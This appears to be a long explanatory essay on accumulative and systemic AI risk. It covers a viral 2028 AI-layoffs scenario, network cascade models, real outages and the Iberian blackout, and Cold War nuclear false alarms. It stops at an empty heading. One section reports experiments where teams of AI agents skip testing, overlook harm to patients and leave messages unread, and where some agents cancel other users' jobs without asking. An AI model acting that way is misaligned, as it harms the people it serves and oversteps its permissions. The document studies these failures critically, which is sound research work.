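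Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) summarized the scenario as one in which very capable AI agents replace much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending collapses. Each company that lays off staff saves money, but its former employees buy less from other companies, which then cut costs by replacing more staff with AI. In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its 2026 peak, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*.

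Trouble then spreads to lenders, in the part of the 2028 scenario that most resembles the 2008 crisis. The audio version by Askwho Casts AI lists a chapter on this called "The Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets". Before 2008, many lenders believed they had spread their risks by holding mortgages from different parts of the United States, but house prices fell nearly everywhere at once, so the losses came together. In the scenario, lenders have similarly relied on professional salaries and software companies' income, and AI undermines both.

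The essay received more than 20 million views on the social network X, and US shares fell in the week after it appeared. Bloomberg suggested that this may have been the first market dip caused in part by a self-published work of fiction. Investors had already been selling shares over various fears about AI for a year, so the essay is unlikely to have been the only cause. If it did move prices, it is a small example of many people reacting in the same way to the same text, but a fall in share prices is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

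The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citadel accused the essay of ignoring basic macroeconomics. Its economists argued that technology that makes production cheaper normally raises output and real incomes, that companies will stop replacing workers when computing power costs more than labour, and that governments would respond to a slump. Here, *g* in the formula is the income that other people lose for each dollar of lost wages, and Citadel expects lower prices, new investment and public spending to keep *g* well below 1.

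These are good reasons to doubt that the spiral would continue without end. They are less reassuring for people who lose their jobs, because higher total output does not by itself give them an income. In early industrial Britain, output per worker grew for decades while wages barely rose, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. Citadel's argument also depends on governments acting in time.

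Even if it happened as described, the scenario would be far less severe than the Production Web. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and the S&P 500 lost more than half its value between 2007 and 2009, so the scenario's figures for June 2028 are not much worse than those of the crisis it draws on, and in one respect are milder. The economy recovered from that crisis, partly because companies eventually needed workers again. They might not if AI could do the work, but past credit crises offer no evidence for that claim about AI.

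### What groups of AI agents have done so far

Trading programs in 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Researchers can now study groups of AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks using tools such as code and messages. These groups are a closer analogue in one respect, because they consist of the kind of AI that the scenarios are about.

A tendency to make the same choice at the same time would raise *g* among such agents. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with groups of nine agents that saw the same record and could complete up to eight jobs. When all nine agents also saw the same number, groups running on the model Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average. When each agent saw a different number, they completed 7.25. The most popular option received almost the same share of requests in both conditions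 (160 and 158 out of 216), but those requests were distributed differently among the groups. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed the problem. Another model, Haiku, picked the same option whatever number it saw, so varying the input does not guarantee varied responses.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic. In one task they wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first target. Treating 27 people at $4,000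 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. Each program therefore showed how its makers had traded lives against money.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from how its members behave alone, or from how the same team did on another task.

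Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they noticed harm to patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

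That figure calls for some caution because another Claude model labelled the behaviours after being told each run's final result, which could have made it more likely to label behaviour in the bad runs as neglect. The same explanation also worked less well for news recommendations, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The remedies give more direct evidence. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent with the authority to fix anything in the program.

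Those agents shared a goal, whereas each company in the Production Web has its own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something closer to the Production Web, using 77 scenarios in which several users competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs, one agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message each other.

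The separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget overnight, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without, against 64% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% with messages and 2% without, against 32% for the coordinator. Larger teams did not make up for this. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did.

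In another setting, the agents arranged group meals and trips. One user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent this request, but the request had reached its working context before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. The rule worked rather like the exchange's five-second pause, since it delayed an action until slower information could arrive.

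In most of these failures, however, the AI agents reacted too little to one another, leaving tests undone and messages unread, whereas the trading programs of 2010 amplified one another by reacting too much. The experiments are therefore better evidence for Critch and Russell's point about responsibility than for a runaway spiral. They are also evidence that better design can reduce the problem. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%. Paliskara and colleagues caution that when agents from different owners meet, nobody may be in a position to appoint a leader or issue instructions. An economy of competing companies would be much closer to that situation than to a laboratory test.

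### Why prices came back

Fast feedback among automated systems is a mechanism that applies well to AI. Companies can cause a crash without a common plan or bad intentions if their systems respond to each other's output faster than a person can follow. This feedback doesn't depend on human greed or fear, so applying it to AI doesn't conflict with Bostrom's warning against assuming that artificial minds resemble ours.

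The flash crash does not support the permanence of the Production Web, because the crash reversed in under an hour. Critch and Russell write that humans fortunately stepped in afterwards and undid the damage, and that this might not always be possible. People did cancel the worst trades, but the pause in trading was automatic and most of the recovery came from buying. Prices could recover because the companies were as sound as before the crash, and because investors outside the spiral had money and could see that prices were wrong. Kirilenko and colleagues think that such events shake some traders' confidence but probably do little harm to the market's ability to direct money and share risk.

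The exchange also had the power to stop trading, and people could do without E-mini trading for five seconds. In Critch's story, no one has that power over the world economy. Countries that regulate the automated companies strictly lose business to those that don't, and by the end people need the companies for food and shelter. Even the best ending that Critch and Russell imagine, an orderly shutdown, brings decades of economic dislocation. These conditions would make a collapse hard to reverse, but they come from the story's assumptions about competition and dependence. The same feedback could also do lasting damage in a power network or an army, because burning out a transformer or launching a missile can't be undone the way a fall in price can.

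Regulators can check for the conditions that allowed the recovery in 2010. As companies hand more buying, lending and contracting to AI agents, each market needs an operator that can halt it, enough participants who don't all rely on the same model, and customers who can manage while it is closed.

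## Blackouts and collapses: how local failures could spread through society

Share prices recovered within minutes of the flash crash, but a failed power grid takes longer to recover because engineers have to restart it piece by piece. While they work, water pumps, phones, card payments and hospitals run on whatever backup power they have, and new failures can begin before the first one is over. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, bases a scenario of social collapse on this kind of spreading failure. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could ruin a civilisation even if no single AI system were powerful enough to do it.

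### Decisive and accumulative risk

In her view, most writers on existential risk from AI imagine a decisive catastrophe, meaning a single abrupt event. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. One superintelligent system that can reach nearly every part of society causes the disaster, and no opposing force is strong enough to stop it.

Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms from many AI systems build up over the years and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, need not involve a crisis. If she is right, people who work on the harms of surveillance or disinformation are also working on existential risk.

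The hypothesis requires that society not fully recover between disruptions, as a simple calculation (not hers) illustrates. Suppose a society at full strength can absorb a shock of size 100. Each disruption lowers that figure by 5, and repairs restore up to 4 before the next one. After 60 disruptions, the society can absorb a shock of only 40. If repairs could restore 6, it would return to full strength every time. So a long list of AI incidents is evidence of accumulation only if recovery between them is incomplete.

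### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants and networked devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

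In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse, and protests turn into riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI faults that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario ends with irreversible collapse as a real possibility but does not describe the collapse.

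She analyses the story in four stages. The perturbation is the initial disturbance, which here includes the harms of the earlier years and the attack on the grids. Propagation carries the effects into other systems, as when the loss of power stops hospitals and markets. Amplification makes the effects larger than their cause. For example, distrust slows the response, which prolongs the blackout and deepens the distrust. In the final stage, transition, the growing pressure suddenly pushes society past a tipping point and into a different state.

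Kasirzadeh's choice of trigger weakens her illustration. She hypothesizes that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show that the accumulated harms matter, she would need to compare the attack's effects with those of the same attack in a world without those harms.

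### Two networks that need each other

To show how local failures spread, Kasirzadeh cites a network model from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The *Nature* version opens with the blackout of 28 September 2003, when nearly all of Italy lost power. The physicists described a loop in which power station shutdowns disabled computers in the communication network, which in turn shut down more power stations. European investigators emphasized other factors, tracing the blackout to a Swiss power line that touched a tree, a slow response to overloading on the remaining lines, and collapsing voltage in Italy.

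In the model, every power station depends on one computer for control, and every computer depends on one station for electricity. Some stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them. The remaining computers may form several separate groups. Only the largest group keeps working, so the stations that relied on computers in the other groups fail too. This splits the power network further, and failures pass back and forth between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail.

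It helps to start with a single network in which each node has *k* links on average, placed at random. If a fraction *p* of the nodes survives the first failure, the fraction *P* that still works at the end satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kP*</sup>)

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. When *P* is small, this chance is roughly *kP*, so a working group can exist only if *pk* is greater than 1. With four links per node, *p* must be above 1/4, so the network breaks up when about 75% of its nodes are removed. The working group shrinks gradually to nothing as removals approach that level.

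With two interdependent networks, a node needs a link to the working group in both, so the chance is squared:

*P* = *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kP*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

Squaring a small chance makes it much smaller, so a small working group cannot sustain itself. The equation has a solution above zero only if *pk* is at least 2.4554. With four links per node, *p* must be at least 2.4554/4, or about 61%, so removing about 39% of the nodes leaves neither network working. Removing 38% leaves 37% of the nodes working, and that share falls to 31% just before the collapse. A single network that had lost 39% of its nodes would still have 54% working.

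Losing 39% of all power stations would be much more than a local failure, but the threshold depends heavily on the number of links per node. At 2.5 links per node, *p* must be above 98%, so removing 2% of nodes is enough to cause a collapse. Real transmission grids often have between two and three links per node, though engineers don't place the links at random.

### What makes the collapse sudden

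The abrupt collapse comes from strict assumptions. Every node depends on a single partner and fails as soon as it loses that partner. Any group cut off from the largest one also fails, even if it contains both power stations and customers. The model includes no batteries or repairs. Kasirzadeh describes the paper as showing how failures overload other components, but nodes in the model fail because they lose a connection, and the model doesn't include loads.

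Relaxing the first assumption can make the collapse gradual. *Interdependent networks* (2010) shows this happening when fewer nodes depend on the other network. A node without a partner needs a link only in its own network, so small working groups can survive. But this result may not hold for networks spread across a map. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012), nodes link only to their neighbours on a square lattice, and any dependence between two such networks makes the collapse abrupt. A single lattice fails when about 41% of its nodes fail, while a fully dependent pair fails when about 17% do.

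Mert Korkali and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017, in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They modelled the flow of electricity and let the communication network help control the grid during a cascade. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the system less vulnerable. The effect of coupling depends on whether the second network mainly helps stop failures in the first or adds new ways for it to fail. AI could do either, since an AI controller might rebalance a grid faster than any human operator, but a grid that could not run without the controller would fail if the controller did.

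### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* (McManus, 2024) reports that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, causing chaos at airports and elsewhere. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* reports an estimate that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion directly.

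The computers failed together because they ran the same software, not because one brought down another. This was a common-cause failure, so the number of links between them hardly mattered. The mechanism carries over quite easily to AI. If thousands of organisations rely on one AI model, a bad update could disable or corrupt all of their systems on the same day. McManus expects such an event to have far greater consequences and be much harder to fix.

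The repair partly supports the second point. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the fix. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode, often one at a time, and delete the faulty file. It took about ten days to bring nearly all of them back. People could do this because they still knew how to run the machines by hand. An organisation that had replaced its technicians with the AI system that failed would have a harder time recovering.

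### Spain and Portugal go dark

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade in the strict sense, with each failure helping to cause the next. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting factors. Voltage in Spain was rising quickly, and generators disconnect when voltage gets too high. Some of the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that raises voltage when there is too much of it. Losing them pushed the voltage higher, which caused more generators to disconnect.

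According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in several provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power, which they correct by cutting off some customers. This time the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers could not help because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Spain's operators had equipment for lowering voltage, but they had to connect it manually. About 58% of it was in use at 12:32, and they had no time to connect the rest.

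The blackout crossed from Spain into Portugal, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from a very brief one in a small area of France. Because of the spread to Portugal, IBTimes' *Interconnectivity* describes links between countries as a way to share power that can also spread outages in extreme situations.

Those links then helped end the blackout. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, reports that the line from France restored power to a substation at Hernani at 12:43, the first on the peninsula to get it back. According to ENTSO-E (2025), power from Morocco followed at 13:04, while several Spanish hydroelectric plants restarted without outside electricity, which is known as a black start. Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, reports that power was fully restored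 at 00:22 the next day in Portugal and around 04:00 in Spain.

France was safe because the lines to Spain disconnected, and ten minutes later one of those lines carried the first power back into Spain. A link that operators can open and close again is therefore much less dangerous than the permanent dependence in the network model. In the MISTER scenario, attackers strike three continents' grids at the same time, so many operators would have no working neighbour to draw power from. They would have to use black starts, and Portugal's experience suggests that these can take several attempts.

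### A bad week in November 2026

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis concerns many disruptions, so a cluster of failures tests it better than a single one. The Associated Press described such a cluster in *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Between 12 and 17 November, systems failed at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by attackers.

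The Microsoft outage spread partly through a measure meant to contain it. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a software defect had gone unnoticed since July in the servers that direct traffic to its email and other services. About 14% of those servers' capacity was offline for an unrelated reason, and traffic from Microsoft Teams had just moved to them. When some servers stopped responding, the system sent their work to the others. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If total demand stays the same, losing 14% of capacity gives each remaining server about 16% more work, and losing 80% gives each one five times its original load.

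Restarting the servers was not enough, because the backlog overwhelmed each one that returned. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, engineers wrote a fix, installed it on one group of servers at a time and let traffic back in gradually. This took almost 24 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no email was lost and that Microsoft plans to divide the system into smaller zones so that a failure in one is less likely to reach the rest.

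The air traffic failure began when a technician installed a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on a fibre-optic line that had an undetected fault, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. The router flooded the network with messages, which disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. The FAA stopped flights from taking off for more than four hours and later switched off the suspect function on about 60 other routers, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

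Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the others by finding software flaws faster than people can safely fix them. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on a security patch. *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), an Observer column by an adviser to technology executives, reports that Microsoft's November security release covered 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier. The staff who install such fixes must also replace old systems and deliver new AI projects, so they may have less time to test each change.

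This is a mild version of the mechanism in the accumulative hypothesis, since one background pressure may be making many organisations more fragile at once. But there is no sign that one outage made the next more likely, and the organisations restored their services, in Microsoft's case within about a day. A cluster of outages also doesn't need a new explanation. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) reports the researcher Rohit Krishnan's finding that the week was the worst for outages since August 2013, long before companies used AI to search for flaws on this scale. Better evidence for accumulation would be repair times that lengthen from year to year, or backlogs of untested fixes that never clear.

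### How past societies fell

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without anything like extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that no past civilisation was as tightly connected as ours. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world, and she thinks a collapse could now spread the same way.

The pandemic is good evidence of how fast harm can spread, but it also shows that connection can help recovery. Scientists shared the virus's genome within weeks, companies had vaccines in use within a year, and by 2021 the world economy was larger than it had been in 2019.

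Connected societies have collapsed before. Around 1200 BC, the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean depended on one another for copper, tin and grain. Within a few decades, the Hittite empire and the palaces of Mycenaean Greece had fallen. *1177 B.C.* (2014), by the archaeologist Eric Cline, argues that these ties helped turn separate troubles, such as drought, earthquakes and invasion, into a general collapse. His 2024 sequel covers the aftermath, in which Egypt survived in a weaker form, Assyria recovered, and the Phoenician cities prospered. The societies differed enough that some of them could adapt.

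Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, surveys hundreds of societies over about 5,000 years in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that states and empires tended to become more unequal and brittle, and that many ordinary people were healthier and freer after these states collapsed. Most of those people could grow or gather their own food, so they could survive without the state.

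Kemp nevertheless expects a future collapse to be far worse. Rulers fighting to keep power now have nuclear weapons, most people depend on global supply chains for food, and threats such as climate change affect the whole world at once. He therefore supports Kasirzadeh's conclusion, but for reasons that go well beyond interconnection. Those reasons imply that the past is a poor guide, so his survey of past collapses can't confirm them.

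Critics of catastrophe scenarios should also be careful about citing the lack of any recorded collapse that killed everyone, since nobody would have been left to record one. Smaller populations have vanished. Norse settlers, for example, lived in Greenland for more than four centuries but were gone by about 1500, after their trade with Europe had dwindled. Historians disagree about whether they died there or left, but isolation seems to have hurt them more than connection did.

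So connection can both spread failure and speed recovery. Recovery depends most on whether some places stay unharmed and can send help. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter warned in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that the next collapse would be global, because no nation can now fall on its own. If he was right, there might be no equivalent of the French grid to send help. But links between countries make them fail together only if they also share a weakness, such as the same software or the same untested safeguard.

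### Evidence for each step

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes a rule for any scenario of this kind: evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human influence. A writer has to explain separately how a failure starts, how it spreads, why safeguards don't stop it and why survivors could never recover.

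They express the last step as a probability. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once it has happened, then the chance of reaching an endpoint by this route is

*p*(1 − *Q*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%. The result is then 0.5% if *Q* is 95%, and 5% if *Q* is 50%. *Q* can therefore change the result tenfold, but studies of blackouts and software failures mostly provide evidence about *p* and much less about *Q*.

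The early steps of the MISTER scenario have precedents. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored it within hours by switching equipment manually. Blackouts have also led to riots, but not consistently. New Yorkers looted widely during the blackout of 1977, when the city was in a severe economic crisis, but the much larger blackout of 2003 was mostly calm. This contrast is some of the better evidence for Kasirzadeh's view that earlier harms influence the effects of a later shock, although the timing may also have mattered, since the 1977 blackout began at night and the 2003 one in the afternoon.

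No precedent covers the final step, from collapse to permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that severe past disasters do not guarantee recovery from future ones or make permanent loss inevitable, and that a long failure to recover does not prove recovery is impossible. The attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario reaches the power grids of three continents, which leaves other continents with power, engineers and farmland. Her scenario relies on the wars that follow to ruin those places too, but she does not say how the wars begin or why nobody could rebuild after them.

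## Nuclear false alarms: what a disaster that did not happen shows

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has described one way that wars like those in Kasirzadeh's scenario could escalate unintentionally. In what he calls a "flash war", the automated systems of two opposing forces react to each other too quickly for people to intervene.

Scharre took the idea from stock market flash crashes. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have nothing like the automatic halts that stock exchanges use. Warships have had automatic missile defences since the 1980s, because sailors cannot always react in time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, Scharre said he expected machines to take over more of the fighting over several decades, because forces that wait for human decisions may lose to faster ones.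 Eventually, he said, thousands of drones on each side might fight along a whole front while commanders changed only their general instructions.

Nobody has seen a flash war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, but no enemy system responded, so nothing escalated. Writers who want evidence about accidental war therefore turn to near misses, especially the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War.

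### NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack, which was being used to test NORAD's computers, somehow reached the live display, and that engineers could not reproduce the failure. It calls the popular version, in which someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

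*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, so they began to alert other commands. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within 60 seconds they noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while radars that were working normally detected none.

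Senior officers held an emergency conference and dismissed the threat in under six minutes, by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight minutes. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board.

Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, someone at a satellite station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test that officers had announced to all participants 72 hours in advance. Officers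 recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. The military had become better at catching this kind of mistake but was still making it.

### Serpukhov-15, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the centre near Moscow that ran the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that sunlight caused the false alarm. The sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite had lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

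Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but they could not see a launch in the satellite's images. Petrov knew that the system was new and unreliable, and he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm.

Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the alarm had probably travelled automatically to the General Staff, and that Petrov added his judgement that it was false. Three levels of command stood above him. Even if all of them had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions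 on their own territory before ordering a launch.

Podvig therefore considers the danger of the incident "somewhat exaggerated", although in 2000 he co-wrote the article that called it "all but disastrous".

| | November 1979 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers that failed | Separation of test software from the live display; rules for launching fighters and the command aircraft | Software for telling missiles from sunlight; equipment checks, which found no fault |
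| Barriers that held | Direct data from satellites and radars; the emergency conference | Visual check of the satellite's images; Petrov's judgement |
| Barriers that the alarm barely tested, if at all | A conference with the president; the president's own decision | The decisions of the General Staff and political leaders; the policy of waiting for explosions |

The barriers in the bottom row may have been very strong, but these two events provide little evidence of it.

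### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties make a system prone to serious accidents. One is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack for correcting a mistake. Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however good the staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, although they may be rare. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. In 1979, for example, the false warning came from software for testing the warning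 system.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, where people do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and staff who could act on their own judgement and learn from errors.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both views against the records of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, since decades had passed without an accidental nuclear war. If the optimists were right, he should have found few dangerous errors and steady learning.

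Sagan found many dangerous errors. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. The military therefore had a warning about test data 17 years before the NORAD alarm.

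Backups also caused danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the crew assigned to report what had happened.

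Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte replied that his group at Berkeley had described how some unusually safe organisations work and had never claimed that they were immune to accidents. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, while Sagan searched for errors that had nearly led to disaster. Neither method gives a base rate, which would require a count of all the errors.

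### Close call or working safeguard?

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, provide part of such a count. The two senators were investigating alarms in June 1980, when a faulty chip replaced zeros with 2s in messages about how many missiles were coming, and bomber crews started their engines. They found that between January 1979 and June 1980 US officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been a threat. Officers escalated to the next level only four times, and never to the level that includes the president. Hart and Goldwater thought that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", since people had caught the machine's mistakes.

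How reassuring this is depends on which alarms count as tests. Suppose that each one has the same independent chance *q* of leading to a nuclear launch. The chance of getting through *n* alarms without a launch is then

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* were 2%, the chance of no launch in 147 alarms would be only about 5%, so the peaceful outcome is good evidence that *q* is lower than that. But officers dismissed most of those alarms easily, so those alarms barely tested the later barriers. If only the four serious cases count, the chance of no launch would still be 52% with *q* at 15%, so the absence of war can't settle how large *q* is.

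It would help to know whether the barriers could fail together. Suppose there are three and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail once in 1,000 alarms. But if a crisis has convinced everyone that an attack is likely, each might fail half the time, and all three would then fail once in eight alarms. Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had come during a confrontation with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. Podvig thinks it mattered that officers expected war to come only after a long crisis, because this let them dismiss warnings of an attack out of the blue.

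Historians could also look for evidence of what officers do when they believe an order is genuine. Podvig describes a near-experiment from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. That is encouraging, but the order was to prepare, not to launch, and officers might have responded differently in a crisis.

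Even basic facts about the American alarms remain in dispute. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert in November 1979. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, which would mean the error got past more barriers than Brown's account implies. Brown had better access to the facts, but he had a reason to defend his department. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. phone call that 2,200 missiles were incoming. Writers long linked this well-known call to the November alarm, but after new documents were released, Kimball moved it to June 1980.

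### From a false alarm to a flash war

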